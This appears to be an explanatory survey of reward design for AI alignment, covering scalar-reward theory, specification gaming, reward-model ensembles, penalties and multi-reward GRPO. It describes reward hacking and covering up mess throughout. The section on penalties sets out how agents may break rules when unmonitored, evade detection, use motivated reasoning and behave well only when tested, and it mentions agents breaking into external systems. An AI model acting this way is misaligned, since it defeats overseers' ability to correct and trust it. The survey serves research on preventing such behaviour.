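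If safety can take any value on a continuous scale, no formula can give each policy a single number that ranks policies by safety first and speed second. Suppose one did. At each level of safety, a fast policy would get a higher number than a slow one, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels couldn't overlap, because every policy at a safer level must get a higher number than every policy at a less safe one. Each gap contains a fraction, so each level of safety would have its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved that a continuous scale has more points than there are fractions, so no such formula exists.

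This obstacle is mostly theoretical. If the company treats differences in safety below 0.001 as ties, there are a finite number of safety levels, and one number can rank the policies. But that number would be a score for a finished policy, and turning it into a reward that an agent collects step by step is harder.

Constraints raise a different problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a small example, adapted here to a delivery robot. On a quarter of its trips, the robot has only one route, which earns 1 point for speed and 1 for safety. On the rest, it can wait, which earns nothing, or take a shortcut, which earns 1 point for speed and loses 1 for safety. The designers want as much speed as possible while keeping average safety at 0 or above. The last column shows the speed score plus λ times the safety score.

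| Use of the shortcut | Average speed | Average safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25λ |
| One time in three | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always | 1 | −0.5 | 1 − 0.5λ |

The best permitted policy takes the shortcut with probability one third. The weighted sum favours always taking the shortcut if λ is below 1 and never taking it if λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, all three policies tie.

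Training can still solve the problem if it keeps changing λ, raising it when safety falls below the limit and lowering it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that λ has to adapt faster than the policy does. In a simple simulation where λ adapted more slowly, the policy kept swinging between its two extremes.

### The axioms behind a scalar reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, used five axioms to work out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are full records of what an agent observes and does. The preference also covers lotteries, such as an even chance of one history or another.

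| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, with C otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. |
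| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step. |

All but the last come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that a preference satisfies those four exactly when each history has a utility and the better lottery is the one with the higher average utility. The last axiom makes it possible to split that utility into rewards. Let *u*(*h*) be the utility of a future *h*, with 0 for an empty one, and compare *h* with the empty future after the same step *t*. The axiom gives

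*u*(*t*, then *h*) − *u*(*t*) = γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*).

If *r*(*t*) stands for *u*(*t*), this becomes *u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*). Applying this equation again to each later step turns the utility of a whole history into a discounted sum of rewards. Researchers call such a reward Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has such a reward if and only if it satisfies all five axioms. They allow the discount factor to vary from step to step, whereas most training uses a constant one.

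Someone who thinks that justice and mercy can't be compared violates the completeness axiom, and the pooled preferences of several people can violate transitivity. Suppose three people rank three answers from a language model as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scalar reward can match these majorities, because it would have to rate A above B, B above C and C above A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward model may hide such a cycle if it fails to distinguish between answers, and that a model that distinguishes them better reveals the cycle but still can't fit it. A separate reward for each person would preserve all three rankings, but somebody would still have to choose an answer.

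Maximin violates independence when it is applied to averages. Food only and water only both get a score of 0, so under independence a coin toss between them should be no better than either. Maximin gives the coin toss a score of 5.

Constraints also break independence. The delivery robot's designers prefer never taking the shortcut to always taking it, because always taking it violates the limit. If each policy is mixed equally with an option that earns 1 point for speed and 1 for safety, both mixtures satisfy the limit. The preference then reverses, because the mixture that includes the shortcut is faster.

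Strict priorities, such as putting safety before speed, violate continuity. If two policies are equally safe but one is faster, and a third is less safe, then the slow, safe policy ranks between the other two. Continuity requires some lottery between the fast policy and the less safe one to be exactly as good as the slow one. No such lottery exists, because any chance of the less safe policy makes the lottery worse than the slow policy, and without that chance the lottery is just the fast policy, which is better.

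### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Some ordinary goals satisfy the other four axioms but break temporal γ-indifference. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that has two actions and must choose a different one in each of two situations. A robot that must paint a hall and a kitchen different colours, one red and one blue, has a similar goal. A blue kitchen must earn more reward than a red one if the hall is red, and less if the hall is blue. A reward that depends only on the kitchen's colour can't meet both requirements.

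Another of the paper's examples is the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both best, then both directions are equally good in every square, so a path that zigzags between them is just as good.

Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen tasks in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expressed the task if it made those policies, and no others, best. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no such reward. The share of tasks that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

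Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three classes of goal and found that Markov rewards can't express most goals in any of them:

- A goal with several objectives has a Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Maximin, strict priorities and constraints all fail, except in trivial cases, such as when one objective is always the worse one.
- A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model caution by taking, for example, the square root of the total. Taking the square root of each reward isn't the same, because rewards of 50 and 50 would then beat 100 and 0 by about 14 to 10. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces such a utility for every possible history.
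- "You should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, not what it does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal. In a house with a known layout, designers can penalise every place from which there is no way back. But the list changes with the house, and no single reward works in all of them.

The modal goal falls outside the five axioms, because Bowling and colleagues assume that a goal concerns only what happens.

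These results depend on Skalse and Abate's strict requirement that the reward rank every policy correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy best, and that policy always takes the same action in a given state, they agree that a suitable Markov reward always exists. A designer could give 1 point for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. They argue that the reward must also rank imperfect policies because training rarely finds the best one. The easier standard also assumes that the designer already knows what the agent should do in every situation, which leaves the agent little to learn.

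Combining objectives becomes harder still when they have different time preferences. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two gives these values:

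| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the person faces the same choice, so they play again, keep playing, and end up carrying out the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that a few plausible axioms, including one that rules out such changes of mind, can't all hold if the combined reward is Markov and the objectives may have different discount factors.

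The remedy is to store one extra number, a weight, for each objective. After a day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned. The drawback is that the first day's preferences determine the choices on every later day. Pitis therefore suggests letting old preferences fade, which matters for a system that serves several generations of people.

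### Rewards that depend on history

A defender of scalar rewards can reply that a reward doesn't have to be Markov. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a goal satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a scalar reward can express it, provided the reward can depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change that step makes to the utility of the history so far.

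Rewarding each increase in the lower of the two running totals handles the per-episode version of the drone's goal. Suppose the drone has unloaded 3 units of food and 2 of water. Another unit of water raises the lower total from 2 to 3 and earns 1 point, while another unit of food earns nothing. Over a whole flight, the mixed load earns 4, and the loads of only food or only water earn 0. The rewards are guaranteed to add up to the final lower total only if they are not discounted. Singh and colleagues train agents on this kind of reward and give them the running totals as an extra input.

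The same approach works for the painting robot, whose reward for the kitchen can depend on the colour of the hall, and for a designer who wants the agent to be cautious about the total. Silver and his co-authors claim that a scalar reward can represent caution. This is therefore correct if the reward can depend on past events, and generally wrong if it can't.

With a Markov reward, an agent that returns to a familiar situation can reuse what it learned there. Learning is harder if the reward depends on the whole history, because the same situation may call for a different action each time. With ten possible combinations of observation and action at each step, an episode of 20 steps has 10<sup>20</sup> possible histories, and the agent will hardly ever see the same one twice. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn from rewards based on the full history.

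A short summary of the past is often enough. The drone needs two running totals, and Pitis's remedy needs one number per objective. Another option is a reward machine, a small program that moves between a fixed number of states and gives rewards according to its current state. For a robot that must fetch and then deliver coffee, the states could be "no coffee yet" and "has coffee". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that reward machines can't express requirements on an endless sequence, such as returning to the charger repeatedly, forever. Designers also have to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

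Adding memory still doesn't let a reward express goals that violate independence. If having only food has a utility of *a* and having only water has a utility of *b*, a coin toss between them has an average utility of (*a* + *b*)/2. This can't be higher than both *a* and *b*, so a goal that prefers the coin toss to either outcome can't be expressed. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of wanting an outcome to have a probability of at least 50%, without caring how far above 50% it goes. Maximising any reward that favours the outcome means making it as likely as possible.

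One response is that such goals are unreasonable, and Subramani and colleagues leave that question open. But a parent with one sweet and two children may sensibly prefer tossing a coin to simply giving it to one of them. A defender of scalar objectives could include the toss in the history and reward the parent for being fair. Similarly, designers who want to limit a robot's average safety violations could treat a year of trips as one episode. These changes recover much of what people want, but they lengthen the history and make learning harder.

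*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the argument about independence to animals. It accepts that having several drives doesn't contradict the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine them into one number. It argues that the difficulty comes from drives that set a minimum, such as enough water to survive. This is convincing if the minimum applies to an average, but a reward that depends on history can express a minimum that applies within each life.

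Separate rewards also have drawbacks. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying a goal and found none that was both the most expressive and straightforward to optimise. Designers can express far more than a single Markov reward does by applying any function to the averages of several rewards. But to get the full benefit, they may need a separate reward for every combination of a state, an action and the state that follows, which would mean 40,000 rewards in an environment with 100 states and four actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that the history of rewards has had less to do with what they can express than with how easy they are to compute with.

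## Whether extra reward signals and constraints reduce specification gaming

Designers may leave part of what they want out of a reward, even if some reward could express all of it. One reason to give an agent more objectives is to cover more of what people care about, which should leave less for the agent to sacrifice. Whether this works depends on what the extra signals measure and how training uses them.

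### What happens to an omitted objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward counts only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world in whatever way raises its reward.

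Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, but because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the reward counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one way the optimisation could proceed if no attribute can fall below zero.

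| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system is an improvement at first, because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. Later, the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh each further gain in the reward, and the designers end up worse off than when they started.

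Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute its objective includes. They also prove that the loss in utility can be arbitrarily large. This second result requires an omitted attribute that can fall far enough, and a world in which no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while total utility stays above a given level.

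Suppose the designers measure diversity and add it to the reward. The three measured attributes then end at about 5.8 each, and the extra objective helps a good deal, raising the final total to 17.3, which is now higher than at the start. But it protects only diversity, and well-being still falls from 7 to 0. The proof applies whether the reward omits one attribute or fifty, so in a world where well-being could fall much further, measuring three of the four attributes might not prevent a disaster.

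The model's assumption that the robot never stops optimising is pessimistic. If the designers had stopped it at the early stage, they would have kept all of the benefit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend updating the reward regularly, similar to the review-and-adjust cycle that Vamplew and his co-authors propose. The model also makes an optimistic assumption, that the reward perfectly measures every attribute it includes. Faulty measurement, such as a camera that registers a floor as clean when dirt is hidden, is a separate problem, and adding more objectives with equally poor sensors wouldn't solve it.

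Something similar can happen when developers correct a reward model. Reward models for language models often favour long answers, flattery or a particular style, and developers try to remove these biases one at a time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one bias can push the optimisation onto another that correlates with it. For example, a model that no longer gets extra reward for length might get more from flattery. Developers can miss this because they check the correction on a fixed set of answers, while training produces new answers that exploit the remaining biases.

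### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also use several reward models for the same objective and distrust an output when the models score it differently. The models in such a group, called an ensemble, are all meant to predict the same thing, so the ensemble isn't a vector reward in the sense that Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

The early evidence comes from experiments on over-optimisation, which is Goodhart's law applied to reward models. As Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, having people judge the answers is expensive, so Gao and others (2023) used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and plotted the proxy and gold scores against how far the language model had moved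 from its starting point. The proxy score almost always kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then often fell. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Coste and colleagues used the same design with ensembles of five proxies. They compared three ways of combining the scores *R*<sub>1</sub> to *R*<sub>5</sub>: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

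mean(*R*) − λ × variance(*R*).

The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to three invented answers.

| Answer | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Fools one model | 4, 5, 5, 6, 15 | 5 | 7 | 4 | −1.2 |
| Fools all five | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer, because one very high score is enough to pull it up. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but all three rank the answer that every model overrates above the sound one.

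One of the two ways Coste and colleagues optimised the language model was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation, and they went up to 12,500 answers per question. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the gold model's choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation with or without the flipped labels, but the mean over-optimised when labels were flipped. With flipped labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models.

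The second way was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Here the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it on their own. They eliminated it when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

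These are good results for a method that takes little extra compute, but the models were tiny by current standards. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million. The experiments also didn't test errors shared by the whole ensemble, which ensembles are worst at catching, because flipping a quarter of the labels only imitates raters who disagree. Coste and colleagues note that taking the lowest score works as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the answer. The five reward models in their ensemble started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same data, and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the final layer. If human raters consistently preferred confident answers to correct ones, all five would learn to score confident answers higher and would agree with one another.

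Later researchers mostly tried to measure disagreement more efficiently or used more sources of it. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) sought to avoid the memory and computation an ensemble requires by estimating a single reward model's uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines disagreement among networks that estimate each action's value with disagreement among annotators who rate it. Training gives the reward less weight when the networks disagree with one another or the annotators do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds with simulated annotators.

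Singha explicitly states that the method assumes the reward's error is larger where disagreement is larger. An error shared by every network and annotator violates this assumption. Ensembles therefore help against accidental errors by individual models, but they do little about a flaw in the data or in what the designers asked the raters to judge.

### Constraints and penalties

A constraint uses an extra signal as a limit. Designers might want a cleaning robot to remove as much dirt as possible while hiding, on average, no more than 0.1 pieces per attempt. During training, the robot receives its usual reward minus λ times the number of pieces it hides. As with the delivery robot's safety limit, training keeps adjusting the multiplier λ, here after each round:

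new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − limit)),

where η sets how quickly it adapts. If η is 0.5 and the robot hides 2.1 pieces per attempt, λ rises by 0.5 × (2.1 − 0.1) = 1. It keeps rising until hiding dirt loses more reward than it earns. The designers no longer have to guess the right weight, because they choose a limit in units they understand and training finds the weight. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, give the example of Safe RLHF, a method from 2024 that trains a language model to be helpful and uses a multiplier of this kind to keep its answers harmless on average.

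*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a simpler version. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid that contains four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can pick up one piece at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so this reward goes up when the robot picks up a piece or covers one. The true reward counts only pieces delivered to the bin.

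One agent trained on the proxy alone. For the other, Osei subtracted 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 points if it was still carrying a piece at the end. The penalty multiplier stayed fixed throughout training instead of rising until the agent met a limit. The table shows what each agent did after training.

| Training | Delivered | Covered | Still carrying | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
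| Proxy only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Proxy with penalties | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The penalties worked because covering a piece earned 1 point but incurred a penalty of 2. A penalty of 0.5 would have left a net gain of 0.5 points for every piece covered.

However, the agents differed in more than the penalties. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true performance then fell back towards that of the first agent. The demonstrations therefore seem to account for much of the second agent's improvement over the first. Osei also used only one grid layout, so the result may not carry over to others.

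A deeper limitation is that the experiment tests an easier problem than the one designers usually have. In every row of the table, the gain in proxy reward equals the pieces delivered plus the pieces covered or still carried. Osei proves that this always holds in the gridworld and presents it as an advantage, because the penalty then measures the gap between the proxy and the true objective exactly. But anyone who can count the exploits can then subtract them from the proxy to get the true reward, and designers use proxies because they usually can't do this. The experiment is fair evidence that a penalty can remove an exploit that designers already know about and can detect every time.

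How large a penalty has to be also depends on when the harm arrives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives −*C* at every step, forever, once it enters an unsafe state. An unsafe action may take up to *H* steps to lead there, and the agent can collect the highest ordinary reward in the meantime. Safe actions are always better if

*C* > (*r*<sub>max</sub> − *r*<sub>min</sub>) / γ<sup>*H*</sup> − *r*<sub>max</sub>,

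where *r*<sub>max</sub> and *r*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. If those are 1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, *C* must be above 1.9 for harm that arrives within 10 steps and above 193 for harm that can take 50. The guarantee covers only the states that the designers have marked as unsafe.

Penalties can't replace the main reward either, because an agent can avoid them by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a penalty but no outcome reward, and their task success fell to zero in every run. It found that penalties worked reliably under four conditions: a program can verify the violation, the penalty doesn't favour one outcome over another, the agent also receives the outcome reward and some credit for complying, and the rule concerns actions that the agent can take and can't fake. Few things that people care about meet all four conditions.

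### Optimising for the worst plausible objective

Ensembles and penalties both depend on noticing where the proxy goes wrong. Another approach assumes that it goes wrong somewhere and prepares for the worst. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on Laidlaw and colleagues' idea of a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. The earlier researchers had trained agents to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one:

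max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>*R*</sub> *J*(π, *R*).

This looks impossible to compute, since infinitely many reward functions qualify, but they found a formula for the worst case. Let *r* be the correlation, and rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If a new policy earns an average proxy reward of *p*, the true reward must improve by at least

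*r* × *p* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *p*²),

in standard deviations of the true reward. The term χ² measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from that of the reference policy. The first part of the formula is the improvement that the correlation leads one to expect, and the second is what an unlucky choice of true reward could take away.

Suppose a traffic system could adopt a cautious policy, with *p* = 1 and χ² = 2, or a bold one, with *p* = 2 and χ² = 13.

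| Policy | Proxy reward | Guaranteed change if *r* = 0.8 | Guaranteed change if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.6 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 |
| Bold | 2 | 1.6 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2 | 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2 |

Ordinary training would choose the bold policy because it has the highest proxy reward. With a correlation of 0.8, the robust method chooses the cautious policy, the only one certain to be an improvement. With a correlation of 0.6, it keeps the reference policy.

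Liu and colleagues report that their method beat the earlier one on worst-case reward in five environments, and that its results varied less when the correlation changed. They also tested a version for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. Designers can see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy is most likely to sacrifice. This is an advantage of measuring objectives separately, and nobody has to choose the weights in advance. But the list of features must be complete, because an omitted objective is still unprotected.

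The guarantee has two other limitations. Designers must supply the correlation, which they can't measure directly while the true reward is hidden, and an estimate that is too high makes the method optimize the proxy too aggressively. The formula also applies only to policies that never do anything the reference policy wouldn't. For other policies, the worst case is unbounded, because the correlation contains no information about situations the reference policy never reached. This restriction rules out a robot's new exploit, but it would also have ruled out a Go opening that no human had played. The method is therefore better suited to systems that need to be somewhat better than current practice, such as traffic control, than to agents meant to make discoveries.

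### The objection to safety as a penalty

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, some researchers argued that such behaviour is what penalties should lead one to expect. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If *G* is the extra reward that a violation brings, *P* the penalty and *q* the probability of detection, training favours the violation when

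*G* > *q* × *P*.

If a violation gains an agent 10 points, the penalty is 50 points and the monitor detects one violation in ten, the expected penalty is only 5 points, so the agent still gains 5 points on average by breaking the rule.

Baum argues that an agent trained under these conditions learns to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. Training can also favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent finds reasons why a rule doesn't apply, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning itself. Separate training in good behaviour may not correct this, because an agent that can distinguish the two kinds of training can learn to respect the rules only during the separate training.

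In the example, any penalty above 100 makes the violation unprofitable. But the required penalty rises as *q*, the probability of detection, falls, and Baum points out that more training can make an agent better at avoiding detection. If *q* falls to one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 10,000. No penalty is large enough to deter a violation that the monitor never detects. Very large penalties also do more damage when the monitor wrongly flags an agent that has followed the rules.

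An adjustable multiplier has the same weakness, since it responds only to the violations that the monitor detects. If the limit is one violation per 100 tasks and the monitor detects a tenth of violations, the multiplier stops rising when the agent breaks the rule in 10 of every 100 tasks. Training can meet the limit by making violations rarer or by making them harder to detect.

Baum and four co-authors had made a broader argument in November. They compare a penalty to a speeding fine, which some drivers decide to pay and others avoid by slowing down only in front of the camera. In one of their examples, an email agent negotiates a deal and must never disclose the private contents of its messages. In some training episodes, the agent can close the deal only by disclosing them, and nobody notices when it does. An agent that never discloses earns nothing in those episodes, while one that discloses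 whenever it won't be caught earns the reward for the deal. Both behave identically in the episodes where someone is checking, so the second agent earns more overall, and its advantage grows with the reward for closing deals.

Keeping the rule as a separate objective in a vector reward gives only limited protection against violations. Baum and colleagues accept that if the rule strictly outranked the task, no gain on the task could make up for a violation. But practical methods enforce such a ranking only within a tolerance, and the separate objective would still count only the violations that someone noticed.

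Better detection makes fewer violations worthwhile for an agent, and perfect detection would remove the advantage of behaving well only when watched. Even perfect detection wouldn't stop an agent from breaking a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty. Tests also can't establish how an agent behaves when it believes nobody is checking, since the agent may have recognised the test. Baum expects a contest between monitors and agents in which even one loss might be disastrous for people.

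The argument is about which policies the reward favours, and Baum and colleagues say that a particular model may behave better than those policies. On Turner's account of reward, for example, an agent penalised for disclosure in enough ordinary cases may form a general habit of discretion that also operates when nobody is watching. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues are less encouraging, since the late version of o3 mostly kept its promise only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

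Baum and colleagues want designers to make it impossible for agents to break rules that no gain should outweigh. For example, an email agent can't disclose a file it has no permission to open. They also suggest rewarding agents for honestly reporting that a task can't be done, which would reduce the incentive to break rules but not make it impossible. Baum wants a training method under which more training makes an agent safer. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* also calls for a different way of training AI, arguing that better optimisers of the present kind could misbehave more severely.

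Blocking an action works only if designers can specify it in advance, as Baum and colleagues acknowledge. In Osei's gridworld, designers could remove the robot's ability to cover dirt. The robot could still raise its proxy reward by picking up a piece and never delivering it. But it can carry only one piece at a time, so the proxy would overcount its work by at most one piece. An agent with access to email and the internet has far more ways to break a rule, and blocking all of them could stop it from doing its job.

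## How combined rewards can defeat the main objective

Developers rarely train a language model on a single reward. They want answers that are correct, but also short, safe and in the right format, so they score each quality and combine the scores into one number. The rule for combining them can ruin the training, even when each reward measures something the developers want.

### How developers merge rewards

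The most common rule is a weighted sum. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that reasons about text and images, trained on

total reward = *w*<sub>1</sub>*R*<sub>visual</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*R*<sub>helpful</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*R*<sub>format</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*R*<sub>task</sub>.

The first three terms reward attending to the relevant parts of an image, being helpful and following a required layout. The fourth covers safety, ethics and factual accuracy. The laboratory chose weights of similar size so that no term would dominate. The finished model did 46.54% better than its starting model on safety benchmarks and 13.45% better on general ones, so a weighted sum can work well.

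Other developers combine rewards of very different kinds. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, trained models on four types of task at once. The main reward was for a correct answer in mathematics and for the share of tests passed in coding. In writing, a judge model checked the text against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and the main reward was the weighted share of criteria it considered met. Every task also rewarded brevity.

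When rewards are added together, answers that earn different individual rewards can get the same total. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "reward-profile collapse" and proposes adjusting each reward's weight during training according to how far the reward falls short, how much it fluctuates and how fast it is improving.

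### Group relative policy optimisation

Many developers train on the merged number with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A program adds up the rewards for each answer.
3. It subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

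For answer *i* with total reward *r*<sub>i</sub>, the advantage is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean(*r*)) / SD(*r*).

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the sample standard deviation is 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. GRPO uses the group average, so it doesn't need a critic to predict the return.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO works less well when some rewards vary more than others. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proved that the advantage mostly follows the rewards that vary most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) = 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 1/5.1 = 0.20 with the first reward and 5/5.1 = 0.98 with the second. The model therefore learns mostly from the second reward, even though both have the same weight.

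The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. In the example, both correlations become 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Changing the scale of a reward, for instance from 0–1 to 0–100, no longer has any effect.

They tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A small Llama model trained with GRPO to write easily readable Japanese eventually stopped using Japanese characters and returned simplified English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability. The same model did something similar in Chinese, as the table shows. The last column shows how often another language model, GPT-4o-mini, preferred the translations to those of the untrained model.

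| Training | Output not in Chinese | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO, with a penalty for other languages | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO, with the same penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Separate normalisation prevented most of the damage, but so did correcting the readability score. With the penalty, the two methods gave nearly equal results. The failure therefore required both a dominant reward and a flaw in what that reward measured.

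*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, introduces nearly the same method to solve a different problem. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns 1 point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both points, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap. GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the totals across the batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

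GDPO can't always learn from groups in which every total is the same, although Liu and colleagues also suggest that it can. If two of three answers are correct but badly formatted and the third is well formatted but wrong, the normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for correctness and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for format. With equal weights these cancel, so the model learns nothing about which reward matters more.

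The reported gains are modest. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Before training, the model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, an American competition, and exceeded the limit in 91.5% of its answers. GRPO cut the share of overlong answers to 10.8%, but accuracy fell to 23.1%. GDPO cut that share to 6.5% and kept accuracy at 29.4%. In a tool-use test, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

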